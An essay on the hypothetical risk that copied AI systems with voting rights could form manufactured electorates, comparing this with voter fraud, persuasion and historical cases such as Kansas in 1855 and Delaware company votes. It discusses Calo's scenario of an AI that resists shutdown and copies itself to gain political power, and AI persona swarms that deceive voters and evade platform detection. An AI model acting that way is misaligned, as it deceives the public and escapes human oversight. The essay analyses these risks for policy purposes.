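# Copied AI systems as voters: the risk of manufactured electorates

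## The argument that copied AI systems could take over an election

A manufactured electorate is a body of voters that someone creates, or makes eligible, in order to decide a vote, and whose votes are all valid under the rules. It can consist of people or companies, but lawyers and philosophers have recently developed the idea for AI systems because software is much easier to copy than a person. If AI systems could vote on the same terms as humans, someone who bought enough copies could own a majority of the voters without breaking any election law. No known public election gives an AI system its own vote, so this scenario is hypothetical.

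Suppose a town of 100,000 voters splits 52,000 to 48,000 against a new airport. If a supporter of the airport adds 4,001 voters who all favour it, the airport wins by 52,001 to 52,000 without any resident changing their mind. The newcomers make up less than 4 percent of the enlarged electorate. The number needed depends on the margin, not the size of the place, so 4,001 new voters would also flip the result in a country of fifty million that split by the same 4,000 votes. If 100,001 newcomers voted together in the town, they would outvote the residents even if the residents were unanimous.

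The other side can add voters too. If opponents of the airport add *a* voters and supporters add *b*, the supporters win when 48,000 + *b* is greater than 52,000 + *a*, that is, when *b* − *a* is greater than 4,000. The residents' views then affect the result only by giving the opponents a 4,000-vote lead. That lead is a big advantage if each new voter is expensive, but it hardly matters if both sides can afford to add a million.

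Swinging an election by adding human voters is slow, because people have to grow up or move into the area, and they have opinions of their own. The worry is that AI voters could be copied quickly and that the copies would not have independent opinions.

### Copies, minds and the vote

A modern AI model consists of its model weights, a file of learned numbers that anyone who has it can copy. Each running copy of the model is called an instance. Instances have their own inputs and memory, so two instances of the same model can work for different people at the same time without contact.

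An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks over many steps with little supervision. *Artificial Persons* (Howells-Whitaker and Lazar, 2026) describes current agents as large language models, the kind of network that also powers chatbots, running inside software that provides memory, tools and the means to plan. Its main examples are Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex.

A digital mind is a computer-based mind that might have experiences or interests of its own. Researchers dispute whether any exist today. An emulation, also called an upload or "em", is a hypothetical software copy of a particular human brain.

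The difference between an agent and an emulation matters for voting. An emulation would start with the memories of a particular citizen, who may have voted last year and would expect to vote again. An AI agent has no such past, so someone would have to give it the legal right to vote.

### Five premises

The argument needs five things to be true at once.

1. Some AI systems hold votes equal to a human's.
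2. Each copy counts as a separate voter.
3. Copies are cheap.
4. Whoever makes the copies can predict or set how they vote.
5. No rule stops this in time.

If all five premises hold, whoever pays for the most copies decides the election, provided there are enough copies to outweigh the margin among human voters.

Premise 1 does not hold in public elections today. *Should AIs be people too?* (Brakel, 2026) points out that the law treats AI systems as tools. The limited legal personhood that companies and some rivers have, chiefly the ability to own property, make contracts and go to court, generally does not include the right to vote. *The Rights Monster* (Hoel and Aguirre, 2026) counts voting among the powers of natural persons and reports that at least four US states already prohibit AI personhood. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) assumes that, by default, digital people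 would start with no legally protected rights. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar argue that an AI system could in principle be a person without being able to feel anything, but they do not think today's agents qualify, and they expect that developers would most likely have to build the necessary capacities deliberately.

The argument is conditional, but it still seems worth considering before a legislature gives AI systems the vote. If the legislature decides how to treat copies only afterwards, the copies may be able to vote on that decision.

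Premise 2 depends on both law and metaphysics. If the town decides that 4,001 instances of one model are a single voter, the count is 52,000 to 48,001 and the copies don't change the outcome. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a collection of expert forecasts, lists the lack of clear criteria for such decisions as a difficulty in its own right, since several instances of the same program can run in parallel. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) leaves the matter open in a footnote, saying that an exact or nearly exact copy might be a new person or might be the original person running a second time. An election office would have to settle the question to know how many ballots to print.

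Premise 3 does not separate the cost of copying the file from the cost of running the copy. Copying costs almost nothing, but running the copy requires hardware. Shulman and Bostrom note that software can be reproduced easily and quickly "provided computer hardware is available". In an election, the hardware cost depends on how long each copy has to run. A human citizen must be supported for eighteen years before voting, but if the rules require only that a copy be running on polling day, the buyer can rent the hardware for that day and then shut the copies down.

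The argument can work with a much weaker version of premise 4. Suppose only a share *p* of the copies vote as their maker intended and the rest vote the other way. Each copy is then worth 2*p* − 1 votes on average, and the town's result flips when the number of copies multiplied by 2*p* − 1 exceeds 4,000. With perfect control, that takes 4,001 copies. It takes 5,001 if 90 percent vote as intended, and 20,001 if 60 percent do. If 50 percent or fewer do, no number of copies is enough. A maker with rather poor control can compensate by buying more copies, so the cheaper copies are, the less control the argument requires.

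The last two words of premise 5 carry most of its weight. Democracies do amend their election laws after something goes wrong. But a manufactured majority that wins once has a say in who writes the next election law, and the human voters may no longer have the numbers to repair it. As for what could stop such a majority beforehand, the admission in *Personhood for digital minds is good* is telling, because it comes from a supporter. That essay favours AI personhood and still concedes that no tools yet exist against "sybil attacks from copied minds". A Sybil attack means gaining influence in a system by creating many false identities that it takes for separate participants. (If premise 2 holds, the copies' identities are not even false, which makes them harder to object to.)

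The same essay gives a reason to worry less. The typical human voter is quite uninformed compared with an AI, so votes for digital minds might lead to better policy. That may be right, but it only supports letting one well-informed system vote. It doesn't justify giving votes to 4,001 identical systems, since the extra copies add votes without adding knowledge. The essay reaches no firm conclusion on whether suffrage for digital minds would be a good thing.

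### Where the idea comes from

The argument's premises come from works written at different times, most of them about other subjects.

The economist Robin Hanson had described an economy of emulations, or ems, in which employers copy human minds as they need them. In *Ideas wanted*, an early discussion on the web forum LessWrong, Stuart Armstrong of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute asked what would happen to one person, one vote in such a world. He listed features that people claim for democracy, including legitimacy, fairness, and stability in the sense that powerful groups compete within the system instead of overthrowing it. He asked which of these could survive among copies, and which should.

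The replies are casual, but several of the later themes already appear in them. One commenter saw a faster version of the old fear that one ethnic group will outbreed its neighbours, and remarked that the slow version already makes people kill each other. Another noticed that people might multiply just before an election and merge again just after it. A third thought that a vote for every instance would make governments ration copying so tightly that most copies would exist illegally, either without rights or in hiding from the state. That last point counts against premise 5, since a rule might well stop the manufactured electorate, but it would also leave a large population outside the law.

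Premise 1 needs little argument for emulations, because the original had a vote. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, took the harder case of a machine that had never been a citizen. He called the problem the "Copy or Vote Paradox" in *Robotics and the Lessons of Cyberlaw* (Calo 2015). He started from a scenario by the legal scholar James Boyle, in which an AI announces that it is self-aware and nobody can discredit the claim. Boyle had asked whether people could then shut it down. In Calo's extension, the machine has read *Skinner v. Oklahoma*, a 1942 Supreme Court decision on compulsory sterilisation which described procreation as "one of the basic civil rights of man". It claims that right for itself, and it can reproduce only by making copies. The copies hold that they should count towards representation in Congress, and eventually they want to vote as well. Beings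 that can copy themselves without limit would overwhelm the system of government if they held both rights, so people must decide which one to deny them.

Seats in the House of Representatives are divided among the states by population, which includes children and others who cannot vote. If copies counted as residents, they could shift seats from one state to another before any of them voted.

Calo has told the story more than once. In a version reported by The Boston Globe (2017), an AI makes ten million copies of itself every second, which would give the airport's supporters their 4,001 votes in under a thousandth of a second. In *Keynote Address*, a talk at a Seattle University law symposium in 2018, Calo said that the AI might also reproduce by combining with another algorithm, and that if it had both rights it could "vote early and vote often". This small change bears on premise 4 because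 exact copies are easier to predict than offspring with a second parent.

This dilemma is less strict than it first appears. The judges in *Skinner* had in mind human children, who arrive slowly and in small numbers, and no court is bound to read a right to unlimited duplication into their words. A state could also limit a right without removing it, by letting the machine make a few copies of itself or by giving each copy less than a full vote. Calo was not trying to rule out such options. The paradox takes up one paragraph of a long article about ordinary robots, and Calo uses it to explain why the article leaves conscious machines aside. Calo avoided the subject because scholars who write about human-level AI tend to pick one manageable question and ignore the rest, which Calo considered cheating. Calo also saw little reason in 2015 to expect AI to approximate human intelligence in the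 foreseeable future. That judgement looks dated given the agents that Howells-Whitaker and Lazar describe, though whether any machine is conscious is still as open a question as it was then.

In Calo's story, the machine wants descendants and nobody is trying to win an election, so the political damage is a side effect. Shulman and Bostrom, who cite Calo, similarly argue that if digital minds come to heavily outnumber humans, ordinary democratic principles would give the digital minds political control, including over taxes, benefits and the system of property. Economic growth alone could bring this about, without anyone planning it.

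Shulman and Bostrom ask what people would accept if humans could reproduce as digital minds can. If anybody could tip garden waste into a reactor and take out a baby every few minutes, societies would surely restrict the practice, or any welfare system would soon be bankrupt. If people could produce exact adult duplicates of themselves, Shulman and Bostrom expect that constitutions would change so that elections were not decided by who was "willing and able to afford to create the largest number of voting-clones". They argue that if such changes would be fair to humans who could duplicate themselves, similar ones may be fair to digital minds. One change they mention is for a creator and its copies to share votes.

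I think most readers would agree that this version of the argument is stronger than Calo's because it does not depend on machines being strange or inferior.

 The difficulty comes from duplication, and a human who could duplicate would raise it just as sharply.

*The Full Rights Dilemma for A.I. Systems of Debatable Personhood* (2023) reaches the same conclusion using a "fission-fusion monster", an AI with a humanlike mind that can divide and merge at will. If each part gets a full vote, the monster can divide to elect its favourite candidate, and presumably merge again afterwards. Because the voter and the maker of voters are the same being, premise 4 needs no engineering; the parts only have to agree on a candidate.

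*Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023) contains the most compact statement of the argument. It is a list of claims that Bostrom and Shulman put forward tentatively and do not endorse in full. They write that once it is possible to mass-produce minds that "reliably support any cause", society must either modify one-person-one-vote democracy or regulate the making of such minds. The word "reliably" expresses premise 4, which Calo's paradox did not include. With this premise, the copies no longer need an interest of their own in the outcome, and can support an airport, a tax cut or whatever else the buyer wants.

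The choice between Bostrom and Shulman's two options holds up only for a society that has already accepted digital minds as persons, and it gives no reason to accept them. A government could also refuse digital minds the vote altogether. If those minds are persons, the refusal itself changes one person, one vote, and so falls under the first option. If they are not persons, the principle never covered them and premise 1 fails.

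By 2026 campaigners had taken up the argument from academic papers. Brakel, writing for the Future of Life Institute, a think tank whose chairman has called robot rights the dumbest thing humanity could do, uses it to oppose AI personhood of any kind. Brakel argues that an AI system could become thousands or millions of near-identical versions overnight, all with essentially the same interests, whereas one person, one vote "assumes persons cannot be mass-produced". Bostrom and Shulman agree that AI systems could be copied this way, but they want institutions in which humans and digital minds can live together, and they assume the voting rules will have to change to make that possible.

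## How a manufactured electorate differs from voter fraud and mass persuasion

The airport's supporters, who trail by 4,000 votes in a town of 100,000 voters, have three ways to change the result. They can break the rules on who votes or how officials count votes, which is voter fraud. They can change the minds of people who already vote, which is persuasion. Or they can change who the voters are, which is manufacturing an electorate. Fraud and persuasion happen in real elections, and people and companies have served as made-to-order voters, but an electorate of AI copies remains hypothetical.

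Overturning a result takes fewer converts than manufactured voters. Each convert takes a vote from one side and gives it to the other, so 2,001 converts turn a 52,000 to 48,000 defeat into a 50,001 to 49,999 win. A manufactured voter only adds a vote to one side, so the airport needed 4,001 of them. Fraud can work either way, since a cheat can add 4,001 false ballots or alter 2,001 genuine ones.

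| | Voter fraud | Mass persuasion | Manufactured electorate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is each vote valid? | No | Yes | Yes |
| What limits the scale? | The risk of getting caught, which grows with every false ballot | The number of existing voters who will change their minds | The cost of making voters, unless a rule caps their number |
| What trace does it leave? | Duplicate records, false documents, counts that don't add up | Messages, accounts, advertising bills | A jump in registrations, in plain sight |
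| Whom does it wrong? | Lawful voters, and anyone the cheat impersonates | People the campaign deceives, if it deceives anyone | Existing voters, whose share of the vote shrinks |
| What can a court undo? | It can strike out illegal votes or order a new election | Usually nothing | Nothing under ordinary election law, because no vote is illegal |

Courts occasionally intervene in elections because of mass persuasion. In an exceptional ruling in December 2024, Romania's Constitutional Court annulled the first round of a presidential election after an online influence campaign.

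The entry on who suffers a wrong is the hardest to defend. Residents could reasonably object that one buyer settled the question by making voters for the purpose, which is why the definition of a manufactured electorate mentions purpose. Their smaller share of the vote can't be the whole complaint. Adding 4,001 voters cuts each resident's share from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 104,001, but 4,001 teenagers reaching voting age would do the same, and nobody thinks they wrong their neighbours.

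### How much fraud there is

Much of election administration guards against fraud, and the best measurements from the United States suggest that fraud there is rare. Double voting is hard to count because public voter files consistently give only a name and date of birth, and many different people share both. *One Person, One Vote* (Goel, Meredith and colleagues, 2020) estimated how many people voted twice in the 2012 presidential election by counting matching records and subtracting the number expected by chance.

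Take all the voters who share a first name, a surname and a year of birth. If there are *n* of them, they form *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. Let *q* be the chance that two different people in the group have the same birthday, and *m* the number of pairs in the file that do have the same birthday. The estimated number of double voters is

*k* = (*m* − *q* × *n*(*n* − 1)/2) / (1 − *q*).

If 300 voters named John Smith were born in the same year, and *q*, the chance that any two share a birthday, is about 1 in 365, then about 123 pairs will match by chance. If the file contains 125 matching pairs, about two of them are double votes. The real calculation is more complicated because birthdays are not spread evenly over the year and some names are linked to birth dates. For example, people named June tend to be born in June.

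Goel and colleagues set aside records with doubtful birth dates, which left 104 million votes. Among these, 763,133 pairs matched on name and full date of birth. They estimated that nearly all of the matches were coincidences and that 21,724 were double votes. Scaled up to all 129 million votes cast, that is about 33,000 double votes, or roughly 1 in 4,000.

Even that estimate is probably too high. A North Carolina legislator appeared to have voted in two states in 2004, but his mother had signed the South Carolina poll book on the line for his old registration. If clerks wrongly record votes for 1.3 percent of unused registrations, these errors would explain almost every apparent double vote. An audit of Philadelphia's poll books found an error rate of about 1 percent. At that rate, the national estimate would fall to about 10,000 double votes, though one city can't represent the whole country.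 *Cross-State Strategic Voting* (Dahl, Engelberg and colleagues, 2023) puts double voting in 2020 at no more than 0.034 percent of registrations.

At a rate of 1 in 4,000, the town would have 25 double votes. Supporters of the airport would need 160 times as many, all on their side.

States can check for noncitizen voters more directly by comparing the roll with other government files. *Utah Voter Registration Citizenship Review* (2026), from the Utah Lieutenant Governor's Office, covered 2,069,640 records and confirmed 27 noncitizens, 13 of whom had voted at some point. It classed another 25 as likely noncitizens, nine of whom had voted. It could not confirm the status of 5,007 people, many of whom had registered before the state asked for identity numbers. Fourteen of the 27 confirmed noncitizens had ticked "No" beside the statement that they were citizens, and officials registered them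 anyway, so some of what looks like fraud is clerical error. Michigan Public's *Michigan election review finds 16 non-citizens likely voted in November 2024* (2025) puts those 16 among about 5.7 million votes.

Prosecution counts are harder to interpret. The Justice Department (2026) announced on November 2, the day before the midterm elections, that it had charged 195 noncitizens in 25 states over nine weeks, and 239 people with voting fraud-related offences since the current administration took office. *US takes mass action on election related crimes ahead of midterms* (Rahman, 2026) points out that these are charges, not convictions. The number also depends on how hard prosecutors look. Raw matches between databases are even less reliable. *DHS acknowledges the noncitizen numbers it touted on voter rolls were inflated* (Joffe-Block and Parks, 2026) reports that the Department of Homeland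 Security first announced nearly 16,000 noncitizens on Nevada's roll, then sent the state a list of 185 it was confident about, with more than 14,000 still under review.

All these methods can miss a careful cheat. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot detect someone who deliberately registers under misleading details. Still, OPB's *Noncitizen voting remains exceedingly rare, new review finds* (2025) reports that a review of state disclosures found very few noncitizen votes and no coordination among them. A large hidden fraud would need many people to commit crimes together and keep quiet, while a manufactured electorate would not need that secrecy.

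### Fake people who sway real voters

AI can already supply fake participants for a political argument. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, a policy paper in *Science*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026) warn of "swarms" of AI agents that run thousands of invented online personas, each with its own voice, and coordinate them towards one goal. Nick Bostrom, a co-author, also helped to formulate the argument about mass-produced voters.

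A swarm would mainly create a false impression of agreement. People judge what is reasonable partly by what others around them seem to think. If several hundred apparent neighbours, in different forums and for different reasons, say they like the airport, a resident may conclude that the town now supports it. Crowds tend to judge well only when their members judge independently, and these accounts all express one operator's opinion, so the resident gives their agreement far more weight than it deserves. The operator can also test many versions of a message, keep whichever works, and stay in a community for months.

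But the personas cast no ballots. The resident still has to vote for the airport, and may not. Earlier campaigns give some reason to doubt that the personas would change the vote. Russia's Internet Research Agency ran a large operation on Twitter in 2016, and Schroeder and colleagues report that 1 percent of users saw 70 percent of its content and that it had no measurable effect on opinions or turnout. They think that reliance on human labour and crude messages limited the operation, and that language models remove both limits, but their paper is a forecast about swarms of AI personas and does not document one deciding an election. Laboratory studies have found that language models can shift deeply held beliefs, but field experiments on influence campaigns have found modest effects at most.

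A swarm must also hide, because platforms look for accounts whose activity is too similar to be independent. Schroeder and colleagues want permanent monitoring for such patterns, with public audits. The swarms they describe would evade older detectors by varying their slang, pictures and posting times. Voting copies would not need to hide their similarity. If an election office ran the same analysis on them, it might find 4,001 voters with identical opinions, but it is legal for voters to agree with each other.

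The two methods could also work together. Giving AI systems votes equal to a human's (Premise 1) requires a change in the law, and a swarm could campaign for it among the humans who have to approve it.

### Why the usual checks would pass a copy

Suppose a legislature has given AI systems the vote and treats each copy as a separate voter. The airport's buyer registers 4,001 copies, correctly and on time. Election offices have several checks that people might expect to stop these registrations.

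An identity check tests whether a registration belongs to a real and eligible voter. In Utah's thorough review, officials first checked every record against the driver licence database, which confirmed 96 percent of voters as citizens. They ran most of the rest through a federal immigration database, then checked the remaining records by hand for misspelt names and mistyped birth dates. No AI system could honestly pass this review today. But a state that let AI systems vote would need an official record of them to check registrations against, and a lawfully registered copy would be in that record.

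Roll maintenance removes people who are no longer eligible to vote. Michigan's grounds for cancelling a registration include death, a surrendered driving licence and a notice about citizenship (Michigan Auditor General, 2026). A clerk has no such grounds for removing an AI copy that is running and registered in the right town.

A search for duplicates looks more promising, since copies might well share a name and a date of creation. Crosscheck, a consortium of American states that compared their voter rolls, flagged registrations with the same name and date of birth, then used the last four digits of the Social Security number to separate real duplicates from coincidences. If each copy had its own number, the comparison would show 4,001 separate voters, which is correct under this law.

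A state could skip that step and cancel matching registrations anyway. Indiana once told its registrars to cancel the older of two matching registrations, and Goel and colleagues calculated how such a rule would affect human voters. Of about 26,000 known duplicates in their 2012 data, seven had votes recorded on both registrations and 2,542 had a vote recorded only on the older one. The rule would have blocked more than 300 legitimate votes for each double vote it prevented. Applied to AI copies, it would remove nearly all of them. But if the law counts copies as separate voters, each removal would take away a lawful vote, which a court would have to restore.

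Signature matching compares the signature on a postal ballot with the one on that voter's registration. Software can reproduce its own signature perfectly, so it could pass this check. Two copies might sign identically, but officials don't compare one voter's signature with another's.

Audits and recounts check whether votes were counted correctly after an election. The State of Michigan's *2024 postelection recount and audit report confirms Michigan's elections are secure* (2025) describes a statistical audit of ballots in 166 randomly chosen precincts and a hand count of the presidential race in 378 precincts. A recount also confirmed the winner of a state House seat after a first count with a 61-vote margin. In the town, a recount would give the same result, 52,001 to 52,000.

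All of these checks test whether voters and officials followed the rules. With a manufactured electorate they have followed them, so spending more on the checks would only increase confidence in the result. The one advantage the airport's opponents have is that the registrations are public. If registration closes a month before the vote, they have at least that month to notice 4,001 new voters and demand a change in the law, though they can no longer register copies of their own.

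### Cases near the border

Some cases fall close to the lines between fraud, persuasion and manufacture.

Registering an AI system under an invented human name is fraud and, in the strict sense, a Sybil attack. It would still be fraud if AI systems could vote under their own names, because the registration is false. An invented person matches nobody else on the roll, so the identity check would have to catch the fraud because Goel and colleagues' method would not.

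Whether copied AI voters are a manufactured electorate or a case of voter fraud can depend on a single provision of the electoral code. If the law requires only that a voter exist on election day, copies that someone makes for that day and deletes that evening are a manufactured electorate, and their votes are lawful. If the law required a month's residence and the maker backdated the copies' records, their votes would be fraudulent.

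Voter fraud and a manufactured electorate can be hard to tell apart even when the voters are human. Dahl and colleagues estimate that 3.1 percent of American voters were registered in two states in 2020, usually because they had moved, and that some chose to vote wherever the race was closer. They estimate that 217,000 such votes involved a swing state. Someone who votes in a former home state breaks the law, perhaps unknowingly, unless they have re-established a legal home there, and the voting records look the same either way. If a campaign paid for 20,000 supporters to move to a swing state so that they could lawfully vote there, it would be manufacturing an electorate out of people.

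Turnout campaigns belong with persuasion. Schroeder and colleagues expect swarms to encourage some groups to vote and discourage others, which changes who turns up. It doesn't change who has the right to. (Lying to people about the date of the election is a separate offence in many places.)

The claim that the buyer breaks no election law is harder to defend against laws on bribery and intimidation. Many democracies forbid paying people for their votes or threatening them. A maker who threatened to delete any copy that voted against the airport might well be guilty of intimidation, if the law protected copies as it protects other voters. But the maker would not need to threaten copies that already favoured the airport when they were produced. Lawmakers have had no reason to specify in bribery laws whether paying for a voter's existence counts as paying for the vote.

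Population growth through births or naturalisation is normally not a manufactured electorate, voter fraud or mass persuasion, even when it predictably helps one party. It does count as manufacturing an electorate if someone causes it in order to decide a vote, as when a government rushes through 50,000 citizenship applications before an election because it expects the new citizens' support. The label is uncomfortable in that case because the applicants may have been entitled to citizenship and may have waited years for it. Parties have also often extended the right to vote partly because they hoped to gain from it. Calling an electorate manufactured therefore does not settle whether its members deserve their votes.

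### Whether a law could turn on purpose

If purpose separates a manufactured electorate from ordinary growth, a legislature might forbid anyone from creating voters to decide a vote. Courts routinely judge intent, and have done so in a case quite close to this one.

In the 1980s the Conservative leaders of Westminster City Council in London sold council homes in marginal wards, believing that owner-occupiers were more likely to vote Conservative. According to the judgment in *Porter v Magill* (copy hosted by Drystone, 2023), in February 1987 the leaders gave officials a target of 2,200 more Conservative supporters across eight wards, then monitored progress towards it. Council papers referred to "new residents" and "more electors", which in many instances meant likely Conservative voters. The Law Gazette reports that the council's auditor called this "a disgraceful and improper purpose".

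Judges disagreed despite that paper trail. The Court of Appeal sided with the leaders by two to one in 1999. The trade magazine Building reports Lord Justice Schiemann's view that councillors may legitimately want their party to win. The House of Lords reversed the decision in December 2001. The leader, Shirley Porter, and her deputy again faced a personal bill of £27 million, according to Accountancy Age's *Auditor wins Dame Shirley fight* (2001).

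So a court can find an improper electoral purpose, but the case is only limited reassurance, because the final ruling came more than fourteen years after the leaders set their target. The ruling imposed a payment and did not revoke anyone's vote. A manufactured majority that governed for those fourteen years could have repealed the offence before the ruling.

The legal ground was also too narrow to support a ban on manufactured electorates. A council holds its powers for public purposes, and the auditor complained that winning wards is not one of them. A private company needs no public purpose to run software. It could say, perhaps truthfully, that it made its copies to answer customers' questions. If 100,000 customer-service agents happened to share their owner's interest in a new airport, they would outvote a divided town as surely as copies made to win the vote, but a test of purpose would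 allow them. The test would also miss the cases that worried Calo, and Shulman and Bostrom, in which digital minds become a majority without anyone planning to win an election.

A better-drafted law could infer purpose from facts that are easier to prove. A court could look at when the copies were created, who paid for them, whether they did any work besides voting, and what happened to them afterwards. The law could presume that copies created within a year of a vote were created for it, unless the maker showed otherwise. That would cover copies that exist for a single day. A buyer who planned further ahead could create them earlier and give them real jobs, but would then pay for many months of computing instead of one day.

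## Earlier electorates made to order, from people and from companies

An English Act of 1695 banned the creation of voters for an election by voiding any transfer of land made "in order to multiply voices", meaning votes. Landowners went on manufacturing voters for almost two hundred years. A shortage of men they could trust, rather than of land, limited how many they could create.

### Splitting land in Britain

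British voters long qualified through property. In the counties, a man who owned land above a set annual value could vote there even if he lived elsewhere. A landowner could therefore divide an estate into parcels that each just met the threshold and put each in the name of a friend, relative or employee. Critics called these men "faggot voters", from an old word for a bundle of firewood that had also come to mean a civilian used to pad a military muster roll. In the eighteenth century, a landowner might transfer a parcel just before the election and take it back straight afterwards, much as someone might run a copy of an AI system only for polling day.

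Until 1872 voters declared their choice in public, so the landowner could check that the votes he had paid for were cast as he wanted. An employee who voted against his employer's wishes might lose his job. Once the ballot became secret, the landowner had to choose people whose politics he already trusted.

The 1695 ban did little, partly because a seller's motive is hard to prove. In the 1840s the Anti-Corn Law League, which campaigned against tariffs on imported grain, openly urged its supporters to buy small plots in county seats it hoped to win. In 1846 a court held that a genuine purchase was valid even if the buyer wanted the land only for the vote. The League's buyers spent their own money and believed in the cause, so it is hard to say whom they wronged, but the League was still making an electorate to order.

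The best-known contest involving such voters took place in Midlothian, the county around Edinburgh, where William Gladstone, a former Liberal prime minister, began campaigning for the seat in 1879. His opponent was Lord Dalkeith, heir to the Duke of Buccleuch, one of Scotland's largest landowners. Midlothian had just over 3,000 electors. Land worth £5 a year qualified its owner to vote, so dividing an estate worth £500 a year could in theory create 100 votes. Gladstone attacked the Conservatives' manufactured votes in his speeches. In April 1880 he won by 1,579 votes to 1,368.

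The Conservatives needed 212 more voters, however many they had already created. That required land worth another £1,060 a year. Each parcel also needed its own adult man who was willing to put his name to it and likely to vote Conservative in a secret ballot.

### Missourians in Kansas

In 1854 Congress let the settlers of Kansas decide whether their territory would allow slavery. When the territory elected its first legislature on March 30, 1855, several thousand men from the neighboring slave state of Missouri, many of them armed, crossed the border to vote and then went home.

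Census takers had counted 2,905 eligible voters a few weeks earlier, but the returns showed 6,307 votes, 5,427 of them for proslavery candidates. A congressional committee investigated in 1856 and concluded that about 4,900 of the votes were illegal and about 1,400 legal.

Most of this was plain fraud. Congress had limited the vote to actual residents, and Governor Andrew Reeder had told officials that a resident was someone who lived in Kansas and intended to stay. The Missourians replied that no law set a minimum period of residence, so any man in Kansas on election day was a resident. The law did have this gap, but the argument fails for men who had homes in Missouri and returned to them within days. In some places, crowds also threatened the election judges or replaced them.

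The missing residence period mattered more for the antislavery side. The New England Emigrant Aid Company helped antislavery settlers move to Kansas, partly so that they could outvote proslavery settlers. Those who stayed were lawful voters, however recently they had arrived. If the Missourians had moved to Kansas for good, they too would have been a manufactured electorate rather than fraudulent voters.

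Reeder threw out the results in several districts and ordered new elections there. When the legislature met, it seated most of the original winners anyway. It then adopted a severe proslavery code and an election law that still set no minimum period of residence. Men who came for a day had chosen the people who wrote the rules for the next election, which is the worry behind premise 5 (no rule stops the scheme in time). Antislavery settlers set up a rival government, and the dispute turned violent. They did not win the official legislature until October 1857, when the governor refused to count some 1,600 votes from Oxford, a settlement with a handful of houses.

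Some historians think that proslavery settlers would have won an honest vote in 1855, which would mean the illegal invasion was unnecessary.

### Buses to Rajneeshpuram

In 1981 followers of the Indian guru Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh bought a large ranch in Oregon and began building a commune there, Rajneeshpuram. Some of them also moved into Antelope, a nearby town with a few dozen residents. In April 1982 longtime residents tried to dissolve the town before the newcomers could take it over, but lost the vote 55 to 42. Followers won control of the town council that November. The town was so small that they could do this just by actually moving there and voting together.

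Wasco County, with about 20,000 people, was harder to win. Two of the three seats on its governing commission were up for election in November 1984. That autumn the commune sent buses to cities across the United States and brought back several thousand homeless people, promising them food and a bed. Its leaders called this charity. Oregon made it easy to register, and if most of the guests had registered and voted with the followers, they could have significantly affected the election.

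In response, the county clerk stopped registering new voters in the ordinary way, and every new applicant had to attend a hearing and show that they lived in the county and meant to stay. Norma Paulus, Oregon's secretary of state, recruited lawyers to conduct the hearings. The commune gave up on the plan and largely stayed away from the polls.

The leaders had also found a bloc of strangers hard to control. Many of the guests left within weeks, and by later accounts the leaders had put a tranquilliser in the beer to keep others calm. Commune members also planned to reduce the opposing vote by making residents too ill to go out on election day. In a trial run in September and October, they contaminated salad bars in the county's main town with salmonella, and 751 people fell ill.

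The hearings suited human applicants, because people who have come for a free bed may well admit that they plan to leave. Such hearings would work less well on AI copies, because a copy could sincerely intend to stay in the county for years, but its maker would decide whether it stayed.

### One manager, 31 votes

Companies, unlike people, don't have to be transported or housed. Registering a limited liability company, which shields its owners from its debts, costs roughly a hundred dollars in Delaware, and one person can register as many as they like. WHYY's *'The stuff of science fiction'* reports that the state has more than twice as many registered corporations as human residents. Delaware also allows some towns to give companies a vote, so its companies are the closest thing in today's public elections to voters that someone can duplicate for a fee.

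In June 2018 the city of Newark, Delaware, held a referendum on borrowing $27.6 million, more than half of it for water and sewer works and most of the rest for a stormwater pond and a park. It was the city's first referendum since 2001, and it drew attention to a little-known provision that gave each company owning property in the city one vote in referendums (Shannon 2019, *Newark asks state to eliminate LLC voting rights from city charter*). A manager who controlled 31 companies, which owned 31 parcels of land, voted 31 times. This was legal, and a company's representative who lived in Newark could vote again as a resident (Delaware Public Media, *Legislation introduced to limit LLC votes in Newark elections*).

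Voters approved the borrowing. Landlords commonly put each building in its own company so that a lawsuit over one can't reach the others, and the manager probably didn't set up 31 companies to win the pond referendum. If so, Newark did not have a manufactured electorate in the strict sense, because nobody created the voters to decide the vote. But one person still cast 31 votes, and officials had no grounds to reject any of them. Amy Roe, a local activist quoted in *Only person with ‘heartbeat,’ not companies, should vote in Newark elections* (2019), objected that the rule used affluence to dilute the votes of "actual citizens of Newark".

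The manager could vote only through companies that owned property. If the town with the airport had Newark's old rule, the airport's supporters would pay about $400,000 in fees to register 4,001 companies, which a developer might well consider cheap. Buying a property for each company would cost far more, unless several companies could share one.

Since 2008, the charter of Fenwick Island, a Delaware beach town with 400 full-time residents, has offered a vote to any Delaware company, partnership or trust that owns property in the town. Nissenbaum (2026) reports in *In Delaware, corporations can vote in local elections* that there are about 200 such voters, including a 65-room hotel. According to Spotlight Delaware, these entities cast 109 votes in the 2024 election, nearly a quarter of the total. The winning candidate with the fewest votes beat the loser by 55. If several companies jointly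 own one house, each can register no matter how small its share, whereas Victorian landowners who divided land to create votes had to make each parcel worth something.

Fenwick Island, however, limits each person to one ballot, whether cast as a resident or for a company, a safeguard that Newark lacked. Reversing the 2024 result with new companies would have taken 56 companies and 56 adult citizens to vote for them. Those citizens could probably have bought shares of the house in their own names instead, since people who own property in the town can vote without living there. The one-ballot limit makes a company's vote much less like a copy's vote.

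The case for company votes is also strongest in Fenwick Island. Its mayor told WHYY that the great majority of the entities are family or marital trusts, which hold title to homes for estate planning. A couple who own a holiday home there can vote, and without the rule they would lose their votes if they put the house in a trust. Delaware House Republicans (2026) point out that the state legislature approved all these arrangements, many decades ago. The town's lawyers argued that owners who pay its taxes should have a say.

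That reasoning is harder to apply to businesses that rent. In 2023, Seaford, a city in southern Delaware, proposed giving companies the vote. The Well News' *Will Businesses Get the Right to Vote in Seaford, Delaware?* quotes an email from James King, a councilman who opposed the plan. He called it "very discriminatory" because it would help businesses that owned their premises and leave out those that leased them. The change needed the state legislature's approval. The New American, a conservative magazine, reported that legislators put it off and could return to it the following January.

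Company voting is more common than these cases suggest. After the Newark referendum, a lawyer for the League of Women Voters of Delaware (2019) read every municipal charter in the state and found that many allowed it, some only in referendums. A few were too vague for the League to tell who could vote. Bloomberg Government's *Science Fiction Come to Life?* counts dozens of municipalities with some form of company voting, including Wilmington, the state's largest city.

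### Whether company votes are "equal"

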